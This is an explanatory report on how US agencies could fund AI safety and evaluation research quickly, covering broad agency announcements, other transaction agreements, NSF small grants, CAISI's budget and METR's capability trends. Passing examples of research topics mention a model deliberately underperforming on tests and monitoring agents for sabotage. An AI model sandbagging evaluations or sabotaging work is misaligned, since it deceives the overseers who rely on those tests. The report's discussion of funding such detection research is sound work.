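# Fast government funding for AI safety and evaluation research

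## How governments pay for research, and why speed matters for AI safety

Governments fund much of the world's scientific research, mostly through competitions. An agency publishes a call for proposals with a deadline, often once a year, sends the proposals to expert reviewers, and signs agreements with the winners some months later. Agencies also have faster ways to pay. In the United States the main ones are the broad agency announcement (BAA), which invites research proposals across a broad area; the rolling solicitation, which accepts and decides on proposals all year round; and the other transaction (OT) agreement, which is largely exempt from government purchasing rules. US defence agencies have used such instruments for decades. Interest in using them for AI safety research is recent, and it comes from a worry that AI systems change faster than annual competitions can fund research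 on them.

AI safety and evaluation research covers how to make AI systems reliable, prevent harm from them, and measure what they can and will do. The main US government body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. A December 2025 list of CAISI's projects, in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, includes attacks on AI agents to find their weak points, tests of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, and statistical work on whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.

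Some AI evaluation work stays useful longer than other work. NIST reports that in April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The result describes only that model and loses much of its value once the developer releases a successor. CAISI has also drafted a guide to measuring "uplift", or how much access to an AI system changes what people can do, and NIST is taking public comments on the draft until February 2027. A sound method for measuring uplift should also work on next year's models.

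### Legal forms and the award clock

A US agency normally funds either kind of project through one of four legal forms. The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 separates three of them by purpose.

- A contract buys goods or services for the government's own use.
- A grant gives a recipient money to serve a public purpose, with little agency involvement in the work.
- A cooperative agreement also supports a public purpose, but the agency expects to take a substantial part in the work.
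- An other transaction agreement is a binding agreement outside those three forms, and an agency needs specific authority from Congress to sign one.

The same research can fit more than one form of funding. A contract would suit CAISI if it wanted a firm to test a model and hand over the results, while a grant or cooperative agreement would be more natural if it wanted a university to improve how everyone scores such tests. The choice affects speed because each form has its own rules on competition, accounting and intellectual property.

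Every type of award follows the same steps from idea to first payment. A researcher has an idea, an agency announces a call, and the researcher submits a proposal. Many programmes ask for a short white paper first, which the agency uses to screen applicants. The agency then selects proposals and negotiates the budget and terms with each winner. The first payment arrives some time after both sides sign, and until then a small organisation may be unable to hire anyone.

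"Time to award" is the number of days between some starting point and the signed agreement. Everything depends on the starting point. Take an invented programme with this timetable:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agency announces the call |
| 30 | White papers are due |
| 75 | Full proposals are due |
| 120 | The agency selects the winners |
| 165 | Both sides sign |
| 195 | The first payment arrives |

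The agency could truthfully advertise a 90-day award by counting from the full-proposal deadline to signature. An applicant who started on the day of the announcement would wait 165 days for a signature and 195 days for the money. A rival programme that took 120 days from announcement to signature would be 45 days faster, but would look slower if it advertised that figure.

None of these counts includes the wait before the call opens. If a programme opens once a year and ideas occur to people evenly through the year, the average idea waits six months for the next call. A rolling solicitation removes almost all of that wait, which can save more time than cutting the review from six months to three.

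Public announcements also make it harder to measure how long funding takes, since an agency may announce a winner long before it signs a binding agreement. In May 2026 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, signed letters of intent to give nine quantum computing companies and foundries about $2 billion, including $100 million for Atom Computing. The department signed Atom Computing's final, binding award about six months later, on 13 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Commerce Finalizes $100M CHIPS Award to Atom Computing* (2026). Neither date shows when the company first applied or when it could spend the money.

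### The argument from the pace of AI

Advocates of faster funding argue that when awards are slow, governments pay for research on AI systems that no longer matter by the time the work begins. The most common measure of how fast these systems change comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). They timed human experts on a large set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and looked for the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they called the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

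*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that by November 2026 the horizon of the best public models had reached up to 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 during a 90-day award process (2^(3/3.6)) and about 10 during a 12-month one (2^(12/3.6)). Starting from 27 hours, models would be able to handle about a week's work by the time the award is signed under the 90-day process, and nearly seven weeks' work under the 12-month one.

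Those factors are sensitive to the doubling time, and METR's estimates of it have changed. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at about 131 days for models released since 2023 and about 197 days over the whole record.

| Estimate of the doubling time | Growth in 90 days | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026) | 1.8 times | 10 times |
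| 131 days (METR, January 2026, models since 2023) | 1.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 197 days (METR, January 2026, whole record) | 1.4 times | 3.6 times |

A three-month process looks tolerable on any of these estimates. A year-long one spans a large change even on the slowest.

The harm that slow funding does to research is easiest to see with tests. Someone proposing a new evaluation has to choose a level of difficulty, and will base it on models that exist or soon will. If models improve several times over before the money arrives, they may pass nearly every task, and researchers can't use a test that every model passes to rank the models or set an upper limit on what they can do. METR ran into this problem with its own tests. In January it acknowledged that even its updated suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed, and by November it had added much longer ones.

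Longer tasks also cost more. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of human comparison data alone. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than $1 million. The cost rises in proportion to task length. If the horizon grew tenfold while the proposal was under review, an equally demanding test of the new models would need 320-hour tasks, 32,000 hours of work and more than $10 million, so the applicant's budget would be wrong by a factor of ten before the project began.

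The tenfold figure comes from METR's tasks, which mostly have answers that a computer can check, and there are good reasons to think progress is slower on other work. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress may not have sped up on work without easily checked answers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that OpenAI's horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

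Naam is right about the level of ability. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is far from succeeding half the time at 27 hours. The rate of improvement is more worrying. In March the agents succeeded at 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long. That suggests that the length of task they could manage at this modest success rate more than doubled in seven months, equivalent to at least tripling in a year, though researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over. The real-work figures therefore seem to support a rate nearer the bottom row of the table than the top, at least where an agent need only succeed about a third of the time.

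The top row may still be the relevant one for some safety research. Finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them are central to CAISI's cyber evaluations. Both are programming tasks with checkable results, the kind on which models have improved fastest. A separate METR study of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The study took 11 weeks, about as long as one fast award cycle.

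### What ages slowly, and what haste may cost

The pace of AI makes fast funding much more important for tests of particular models than for theory or methods of measurement, which stay useful for longer. METR's time horizon, for example, was defined in March 2025 and was still in use in November 2026, after METR had overhauled the underlying set of tasks. Statistical work on the uncertainty of test scores should last at least as long. Mathematical results last longest. NIST has publicised a proof that extends to AI the logic Kurt Gödel used in his incompleteness theorems, which are nearly a century old. Taking nine months longer to fund that proof would have done little harm.

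The length of the project matters too. Suppose a research team needs two years. With a three-month award process, it finishes 27 months after the announcement, and with a 12-month process it finishes after 36. On the 3.6-month trend, the time horizon would have grown about 180-fold in the first case and about 1,000-fold in the second. The trend is unreliable that far ahead, but the example shows why a fast award won't make a two-year project timely if the work is useful only for today's models. A fast award helps when the project is also short, or when its early results guide later work.

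An agency can save time by asking for shorter proposals, using fewer reviewers, or giving reviewers less time, but any of these may let weak work through. The risk seems especially high for evaluation research, because a poor test can look convincing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking went through will record a success even if the agent made a serious mistake, and only someone who reads the whole sequence of steps will notice.

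Telling a useful evaluation from a useless one also takes expert judgement. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and had its own staff score them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Human researchers still have to design evaluations, which is a reason to fund them soon, but experts still have to judge the work, which limits how much of the review an agency can safely skip. Most of the evidence on whether fast programmes fund worse research comes from fields other than AI.

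### The US and British testing bodies

CAISI has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The government's website now lists it as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The latest change is consistent with Executive Order 14434, which directed the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) explains. Most documents about the center predate this change and call it CAISI.

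Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at only $10 million a year, a tenth of what the Commerce Department awarded to Atom Computing alone. That is also about what the human comparison data for one set of 320-hour tasks would cost. Even so, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

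The natural comparison for CAISI is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which has a similar job and also lacks direct regulatory powers. Press accounts differ on how much more money UK AISI has. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies around $80 million for UK AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the summer of 2026, says that UK AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. But Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, which brings CAISI's funds for the year to about $15 million. If "six times" refers to that total, UK AISI has a little under $90 million, and the two accounts differ mainly in what they count as CAISI's funds.

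Transformer adds that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weaker evidence than the difference in money and staff, because companies choose what to put in those documents and some of CAISI's testing can take place in classified settings.

CAISI's leadership has also been unsettled. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent head in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by then the administration had also asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

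In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The Associated Press later wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research, but this is slightly overstated because the draft guide on uplift and recommended practices for handling incidents during training and testing are public. The center no longer publishes assessments of particular models, which outside researchers could have used to check their own results and to see which tests had become too easy for the newest systems.

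Members of Congress have proposed giving the center more money and a stronger legal basis. For now, it is mainly a laboratory that runs its own tests. Its December 2025 invitation to outside experts lists federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits as examples of ways to take part, but does not mention a grant competition.

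## Broad agency announcements and rolling solicitations

CAISI or another US agency could use a broad agency announcement (BAA), one of the established ways to pay outside researchers, to fund work on AI evaluation. In a BAA, the agency describes the problems that interest it and lets researchers propose the work. Ordinarily, an agency buying research writes a specification and asks for bids. The rules for BAAs are in Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US federal contracts.

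### What a BAA may fund

Under the codified rule, *35.016 Broad agency announcement* (2025), an agency may use a BAA for basic research, applied research, and development not tied to a specific system or hardware. The agency must also reasonably expect "meaningful proposals with varying technical/scientific approaches". If every competent bidder would do the work in much the same way, the agency must use another method to buy it. The announcement must describe the research interest, the selection criteria and their relative importance, the period for accepting proposals, and how to submit one.

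Defence agencies can use BAAs for a wider range of work than civilian agencies can. Their supplement to the FAR, *235.016 Broad agency announcement* (2025), extends BAAs as far as advanced components and prototypes. This follows a change, explained in a Federal Register rule notice (2019), that replaced "basic research" with "science and technology" in the legal definition of competitive procedures. NIST, as a civilian agency, has only the narrower FAR authority.

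The main rule now exists in two versions. In 2025 the Trump administration began rewriting the whole FAR to remove whatever Congress had not required. Agencies adopted the new text through "class deviations", which let them depart from the codified rules, and many have already issued contracts on the new terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. Formal rulemaking began on 23 June 2026 with a release that the White House budget office, OMB (2026), called the first of three. It covered the parts on publicity and competition but not Part 35, according to GovExec's *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (2026).

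The new BAA rule, numbered 35.102 in the government's *FAR Overhaul*, covers the same kinds of research as the old one and keeps the scientific review and the yearly public notice. Most of the cuts were to the surrounding material. Schwabe's marked-up comparison, *FAR Part 35* (2025), shows that the overhaul removed long passages on how to write work statements, choose a contract type and supervise subcontractors.

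### Why judging proposals separately counts as competition

Two teams answering the same BAA may propose entirely different projects, such as a statistical method for comparing test scores and a tool that monitors an AI agent for signs of sabotage. The agency has no common specification to rank them against, so the rule requires a written evaluation of each proposal but not a comparison between them. Reviewers look mainly at technical merit, importance to the agency's programmes and whether money is available. Costs must be realistic and reasonable, but the agency does not select proposals by lowest price.

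The old Part 35 explained, in a passage the overhaul removed, that most research contracts pursue objectives for which nobody can describe the work precisely in advance. Separate evaluation also speeds up decisions, because an agency can decide on a proposal as soon as its reviewers finish. In a competition over a common specification, it has to wait for all the bids.

This arrangement has to fit the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which makes "full and open competition" the default for federal contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) describes this rule and its seven exceptions. A BAA does not need an exception, even though researchers compete for the agency's money and not to do the same job. Under the FAR's *Subpart 6.1*, choosing research through a BAA counts as a competitive procedure if the announcement is open to everyone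 capable of meeting the government's needs and the proposals go through peer or scientific review. The rewritten Part 6 in the *FAR Overhaul* keeps the same basic test.

Because of its legal status, a BAA award doesn't need the written justification that an agency usually has to prepare when it picks a research team without competition. Above $900,000, someone other than the contracting officer must also approve that justification. These rules also apply when a researcher sends in an unsolicited proposal because no open announcement covers the idea.

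But an agency can't skip the scientific review to save time, because the award would then no longer count as competitive under this rule. It can, however, keep the review short. The FAR's BAA provisions set no minimum number of reviewers and no minimum reading time, so a quick review by a few qualified people seems to satisfy them.

### The notice periods

Research contracts above the simplified acquisition threshold, which is $350,000 for most purchases, also have minimum notice periods. Under *Subpart 5.2* (2026), an agency must publish a notice at least 15 days before it issues the solicitation and leave at least 45 days between the notice and the deadline for proposals. The 15 days count toward the 45, so applicants may have the full solicitation for only 30 days. The rewritten Part 5 in the *FAR Overhaul* sets the same minimums.

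Those 45 days take up part of the timetable for a BAA with one closing date. A BAA that stays open can go through the wait just once, because FAR 35.016 exempts individual contracts under a BAA from separate notices as long as the agency publicises the BAA itself at least once a year. For example, a team that sends a proposal in the seventh month does not trigger another 45-day wait.

### From announcement to award

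The research offices of the US Army, Navy and Air Force fund university teams through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which has published dates for nearly every step. MURI awards grants, so it follows the defence department's grant regulations instead of FAR Part 35, but it has the same stages as a BAA that starts with white papers. Its fiscal year 2026 competition had 22 topics, including "Evaluation and Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI". The timetable comes from the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2025) and the Office of Naval Research web page that announced it.

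| Step | Planned date | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 4 March 2025 | 0 |
| White papers due | 2 May 2025 | 59 |
| Feedback on white papers | 13 June 2025 | 101 |
| Full proposals due | 5 September 2025 | 185 |
| Winners notified | January 2026 | 303 to 333 |
| Grants start | 1 May 2026 | 423 |

A MURI white paper is at most four pages, plus references and CVs, and describes the problem, approach, team and rough cost. The official in charge of the topic reads it, alone or with a panel, then encourages or discourages a full proposal and sometimes suggests a different combination of researchers. White papers are optional, but the offices strongly recommend them.

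The full proposal has up to 25 pages of technical material, followed by a detailed budget and many forms. Government scientists assess the research first, and business staff assess the costs. Outside experts may advise, but only government employees can decide.

Selection at this stage does not guarantee a grant. Before negotiating the award, the grants office must analyse the costs, check that the university is fit to receive the money, and confirm that funds are available. Officials also review the selected researchers for undue foreign influence, and if they find a risk, the university has to agree on ways to reduce it. The notice excludes this security process from "time-to-award", so the statistics could understate the actual wait by the length of the review.

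The plan allowed 423 days from the announcement to the start of the grants, 238 of them after the deadline for full proposals. Over that period, the time horizon of AI models would have grown more than fourfold on even the slowest of METR's estimates. That matters less for the generative AI topic than for a test of one model, because the Navy wanted a general theory and methods that could evaluate "any pre-trained" model. Still, the topic description focused on ChatGPT-era worries such as made-up answers, and a five-year grant that started on schedule would run until 2031.

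### What the white-paper stage saves, and what it costs

ExecutiveGov reported that reviewers in that competition received 451 white papers, requested 74 full proposals and chose 20 teams. The winners will share $150 million over five years.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Share of all white papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White papers | 451 | | |
| Full proposals | 74 | 16.4% | 16.4% |
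| Awards | 20 | 27.0% | 4.4% |

More than one in four of the teams that wrote full proposals won an award. If all 451 teams had written full proposals for the same 20 awards, fewer than one in 22 would have won.

Judging by the page limits, this saved applicants roughly two-thirds of the writing. With one stage, 451 proposals of 25 pages would have come to 11,275 pages. With two, applicants wrote at most 1,804 pages of white papers and 1,850 pages of full proposals, or 3,654 in all. Reviewers had correspondingly less to read, and teams that did not submit full proposals also avoided preparing the budgets and forms.

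This comparison assumes that every team would have written a full proposal without a white-paper stage. Some surely would not have applied, since a four-page paper takes so little work that even teams with little chance may submit one. But 3,654 pages equals only 146 full proposals, so the white-paper stage reduced the total amount of writing unless more than two-thirds of the teams would not have applied without it.

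The white paper stage saved applicants work but made the process longer. The offices scheduled 42 days to respond to the white papers and another 84 days before full proposals were due. Without this stage, they could have set the deadline for full proposals somewhat later than 2 May to allow for the extra writing, so the stage added between 42 and 126 days. A team could start its full proposal while it waited, but it might then do work that the white paper was meant to spare it.

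Much of that delay looks avoidable. The average topic attracted about 20 white papers, or some 82 pages of main text, and an official does not need six weeks to read that much. A programme that answered within ten days could keep nearly all of the saving and shorten the process by a month. Even abolishing the white papers would not have made MURI fast, because more than half of the schedule came later.

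A short first stage can also eliminate good research. At least 377 of the white papers never led to a full proposal, and nobody knows how many of those projects would have scored higher than the funded ones in a full review. The risk is probably greater for unusual ideas, which take longer to explain than familiar ones.

### One deadline, an open door, or short calls

MURI has a single closing date. This suits an agency that wants to see all the proposals before dividing a fixed budget, even if the law does not require it to compare them. The agency can also assemble its reviewers just once. However, anyone who has an idea after the deadline must wait for the next competition, if there is one.

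An agency can instead leave a BAA open all year and review proposals as they arrive, since the FAR lets it judge each one separately. But it then has to decide whether to fund a fairly good proposal in March or save the money for a better one that might arrive in August. If it spends freely early on, later applicants may be rejected only because the budget has run out. The call is no longer rolling in any useful sense if the agency holds money back or waits until it has enough proposals for a panel.

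The third arrangement combines a standing announcement with short calls. The agency sets the general conditions once, including who may apply and how it will judge proposals, and then issues calls on particular problems, each with its own deadline. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has used this pattern for its AI Exploration calls, although those lead to other transaction agreements instead of FAR contracts. In AI safety, an agency could use it to issue a call about a newly discovered weakness within days of learning about it. Researchers with other ideas would still have to wait for a suitable call. Under the FAR, a contracting officer would also have to decide whether a new call needed its own 45-day notice, because FAR 35.016 does not clearly settle this.

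A small wording change in the FAR overhaul makes it slightly less certain that agencies can keep calls open. The codified rule requires a BAA to specify the "period of time" in which the agency will accept proposals. The new one requires "the proposal due date", which, read literally, suggests a single deadline. But the new rule also requires agencies to publish the notice at least once a year, which would make little sense if BAAs could not stay open for long periods. An agency could probably comply by setting a due date a year away and reviewing proposals as they arrive. If Part 35 goes through formal rulemaking, the government could remove the doubt by restoring the old phrase.

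None of these designs forces an agency to act quickly. In April 2025 the Army posted a forecast for a BAA on fundamental AI research, to be run by its Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. Universities, non-profits, companies and foreign organisations could all apply, and the legal authorities went well beyond ordinary contracts. Yet on 13 May 2026, 392 days after the forecast, the listing for Army Contracting Command's *Broad Agency Announcement for Fundamental AI Research* (2025) still had no opening date, deadline, award date or budget.

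The Army may have funded research despite the empty listing. It had attached the text of the BAA eight days after posting the forecast, and federal contract opportunities appear on a different website from grants. Someone may also have neglected to update the page. But although the Army had chosen a flexible instrument, a researcher who found the listing in May 2026, more than a year later, could not have learned from it when to apply or how much money was available.

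### The National Science Foundation's open calls and small grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US funder of university research, works mainly through grants, so the FAR's rules on BAAs do not govern its competitions. Many of its programmes accept proposals at any time, but outside experts still review most proposals, and NSF generally aims to answer within six months.

NSF can also award two kinds of small grant without review by outside experts. RAPID grants are for urgent research, and EAGER grants are for early work on untested ideas that could change a field. The limits below come from the edition of NSF's *Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* that took effect in May 2024.

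| | RAPID | EAGER |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Urgent access to data, facilities or equipment | Untested, potentially transformative ideas |
| Maximum award | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Maximum length | One year | Two years |
| Project description | Up to 5 pages | Up to 8 pages |
| Required review | Internal only | Internal only |

Researchers must contact an NSF programme officer and get written approval before submitting a proposal. This exchange, often a conversation, serves the same purpose as a white paper. The programme officer may consult outside reviewers but does not have to. The decision therefore depends heavily on one official's judgement, so keeping the grants small is a sensible precaution.

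RAPID covers only research that is urgent because researchers may soon lose access to what they need to study, such as evidence left by a disaster. A team that needed to study an AI model before its developer withdrew it would have a good case, but the speed of AI progress probably would not be enough on its own.

EAGER is the more natural choice for a new evaluation method if the method is too speculative for an ordinary NSF proposal. However, its grant limit would be low for work on long tasks. By the earlier estimate, the human comparison data for one set of 32-hour tasks could easily cost more than three times the maximum grant. An EAGER grant could pay for a pilot with a handful of tasks.

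### Research or a service?

The hardest question for an AI testing body is whether the work it needs counts as research. The FAR defines applied research as work that tries to exploit scientific discoveries or improvements in methods and to advance the state of the art. The Defense Acquisition University's guide *Contracting Cone* says contracting officers cannot use a BAA for ordinary services, advisory services, a specific system or products in quantity.

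Developing a new way to detect whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test is research, because nobody knows the best approach and different teams would try different ones. Running an established set of tests on each new model is a service, even if the staff need doctorates to do it. The agency can specify the work in advance, and it wants the same procedure every time because varying the methods between models would make the results worse.

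Many real projects contain some of each:

- *A new benchmark with human comparison data.* Designing the tasks and checking that they measure the intended ability is research. Paying specialists to attempt them can be part of that project, but a separate contract for their time alone looks like a service.
- *Attacks on a named model to find its weak points.* A study that compares new methods of attack is research. If the agency only wants a list of flaws before it starts using the model, it is buying a security test.
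- *Testing software.* An agency could fund research on how to test AI agents safely. It could not use a BAA to order the particular platform on which its own staff will run the tests.

The word "evaluation" in the FAR's definition of development does not settle these cases. The definition includes "testing, or evaluation of a potential new product or service", but only as part of work to develop or improve a product to meet specific requirements. A government laboratory that checks a company's finished but unreleased AI model is not doing that work. Even if the tests did count as development, the BAA rule excludes development of a specific system.

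A BAA makes sense if the agency could learn something different from each proposal. If it would fund only the cheapest competent team, it should hold an ordinary competition. Calling a service "research" to save time also carries a legal risk, because companies shut out of a federal contract can challenge how the agency limited competition, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

Work that qualifies as research may still need a grant rather than a contract. The rewritten Part 35 keeps the usual division between the two, so CAISI could sign a contract for a method that its own laboratory intended to use, but not for one meant mainly to improve testing elsewhere. A single announcement can offer several types of award if the agency has the authority for each, as the Army's did.

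These limits are a problem for AI safety because tests of particular models benefit most from quick funding, but the more routine the tests are, the less likely they are to qualify for a BAA. An agency that needs outsiders to test next month's model would do better to have a service contract in place before the model appears, and to use BAAs to fund research into which tests it should run.

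## Other transactions, commercial solutions openings and prizes

An agency can avoid the FAR's 45-day notice period and nearly all its other rules by signing an other transaction (OT) agreement instead of a contract. NASA has had a version of this power since 1958. Congress gave it to DARPA in 1989, extended it to the whole defence department two years later and expanded it to cover prototypes in the 1990s, according to DARPA's training slides, *Other Transaction Agreements* (2026). The department committed $1.8 billion through OTs for prototypes and production in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

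### Research, prototype and production agreements

The defence department has three main types of OT, and the choice affects what a recipient has to contribute and what can follow.

| | Research OT | Prototype OT | Production OT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 10 U.S.C. 4021 | 10 U.S.C. 4022 | 10 U.S.C. 4022(f) |
| Purpose | Support basic, applied or advanced research | Build or demonstrate something of use to the department | Produce, maintain or put into use a successful prototype |
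| Recipient's share of the cost | Half, where practicable | None, if the project meets another condition | None required |
| Production award without a new competition | No | Yes, if the first award was competitive and the prototype succeeded | Not applicable |

The National Law Review's *Other Transactions* reports that research OTs cannot move straight to production. They are therefore a poor choice if the department expects to use the result itself.

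A prototype OT must meet at least one of four conditions in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*:

- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part in the project.
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
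- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement, because it allows business arrangements or attracts suppliers that a contract could not.

A nontraditional defense contractor is one that has not worked for at least a year on a defence contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards, which dictate how contractors record and allocate their costs. Companies of any size can qualify, and GAO lists Microsoft as nontraditional. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) reports that the 2026 defence act raised the threshold for full coverage from $50 million to $100 million. With fewer companies subject to the full standards, the category will probably grow soon.

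A university or a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems could meet the first condition on its own and pay nothing towards the project. Under a research OT, the department would ask it to match the government's money where practicable, which few nonprofits could do. A prototype OT can therefore cost a research group less, as long as its work counts as a prototype.

### What the exemptions remove

OTs are exempt from the FAR, the Competition in Contracting Act, the cost accounting standards and the duty to certify cost data. They are also exempt from the Bayh-Dole Act, which sets the default rules on who owns inventions made with federal money. The OT statute still requires competition "to the maximum extent practicable" for prototypes, but it doesn't set how long a call must stay open, so an agency can give applicants ten days or thirty.

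This freedom does not necessarily make an OT quick to sign. The FAR supplies standard clauses for a contract, while the two sides may have to write an OT from scratch. DARPA, which has used OTs for longer than any other defence agency, warns in its training that research OTs are "often more time-consuming" than ordinary research contracts that reimburse costs. They also require more of the official who runs the project.

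An agency can avoid most of that work by setting the terms in advance. DARPA's Advanced Research Concepts programme offers what it calls a negotiation-free research OT, worth up to $300,000, to pay for one person's work for a year. Applicants send a five-page abstract, and DARPA invites the promising ones to give an oral presentation. Winners then have 15 days to return the signed agreement. DARPA expects to fund about 200 ideas a year this way. A fast fund for AI safety research would do well to copy the fixed terms, because a small research group gains little from negotiating every clause and may not have a lawyer to do it.

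The exemptions also remove some protection for the public. The government sees less of a contractor's costs, and GAO warns that this increases the risk of overpaying. GAO examined 18 weapon programmes that had used prototype OTs and found that ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly to get a better view of costs. A prototype OT worth more than $5 million must normally let GAO's head examine the recipient's records, unless the recipient has had no other recent agreement with audit rights. This requirement would not apply to a $1 million evaluation project.

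The public also sees less, because information that applicants submit during the award process is exempt from freedom-of-information requests for five years. GAO found that the department itself did not systematically track how many prototypes led to standard production contracts.

Losing applicants also have fewer ways to challenge a decision because, as DAU explains, the usual bid protest rules do not apply. GAO can consider whether an agency improperly used an OT when it needed a procurement contract, and some disputes may go to the US Court of Federal Claims. An applicant who thinks the reviewers misjudged its proposal has much less recourse. This protects the timetable but removes a check on favouritism, which matters in a field where many of the qualified reviewers and applicants know each other.

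Criminal laws on false claims, civil rights law, export controls and procurement ethics rules still apply. For small AI safety awards, the loss of cost oversight seems tolerable because there is little money to lose. Secrecy would do more harm, since other researchers need to see a test to find its faults. An agency can guard against secrecy by writing publication into the agreement. In a large microelectronics programme, DARPA waived its usual restrictions and asked the recipient to notify it of public releases instead of seeking approval. Export controls and limits on sensitive information remained.

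### Consortia

An agency can also make OT awards through a consortium, a standing group of companies, universities and nonprofits with an interest in one area of technology. A management organisation, usually a nonprofit, sits between the agency and the members. The process is roughly this:

1. The agency signs a base agreement that covers the consortium's work.
2. When the agency has a problem to solve, the manager sends the members a request for proposals.
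3. Members submit proposals, and the agency chooses which to fund.
4. The agency pays the manager, which passes the money to the chosen members. The manager also receives a fee for its services.

The base agreement saves time on every later project because the agency and the members have already settled many of the terms. The manager also recruits members and handles paperwork that a small agency might struggle with. The agency pays the manager's fee in return, and non-members have to join before they can compete. Spending records often name the manager as the recipient, which makes it harder to see who did the work.

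DARPA has used a different version for university research. For the JUMP 2.0 programme, it signed a single research OT with SRC, a semiconductor research organisation whose industry members pay half the cost. SRC held a competition and made awards to seven university-led centres, with 141 academic researchers at 42 universities. A governing council with representatives from DARPA, SRC and several member companies evaluated the proposals.

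A similar consortium for AI safety could double the government's money and give researchers access to engineers at the leading developers. But companies would help choose the research that tests their own products, and a developer might prefer studies of dangers it had already dealt with. Chip companies have no comparable reason to want a weak result from research on better chips. If an agency took the developers' money for AI evaluation, it should not let them help select the research.

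### Commercial solutions openings

A commercial solutions opening (CSO) is a way to choose whom to fund, whereas an OT is a type of agreement. The best-known example is run by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. The unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026) contains its current rules, which use the prototype OT statute. The unit posts a problem, called an area of interest, and companies respond in three stages. The typical figures below come from one of the unit's slides, on the website of the military health research conference MHSRS.

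| Stage | What the company provides | Approximate number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Solution brief | Five pages or 15 slides on the technology and the company | 20 to more than 110 |
| Pitch | A presentation, with a rough price, schedule and claims to intellectual property | 5 to 20 |
| Full proposal | A work plan, a total price and negotiated terms | 1 to 5 |

Calls stay open for about ten business days. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Work With Us* says the unit will reply within 30 days to companies it wants to hear more from. As in a BAA, reviewers judge each brief on its own merits rather than against the others, although the unit may limit how many companies it invites to pitch.

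The Defense Innovation Unit's *We Are* advertises awards "in as few as 60 to 90 days" without specifying when that period starts, and the conference slide lists the same range as a goal. However, if the unit likes a pitch but has no money for it, under the rules the company can remain eligible for 180 days before it hears whether to write a full proposal.

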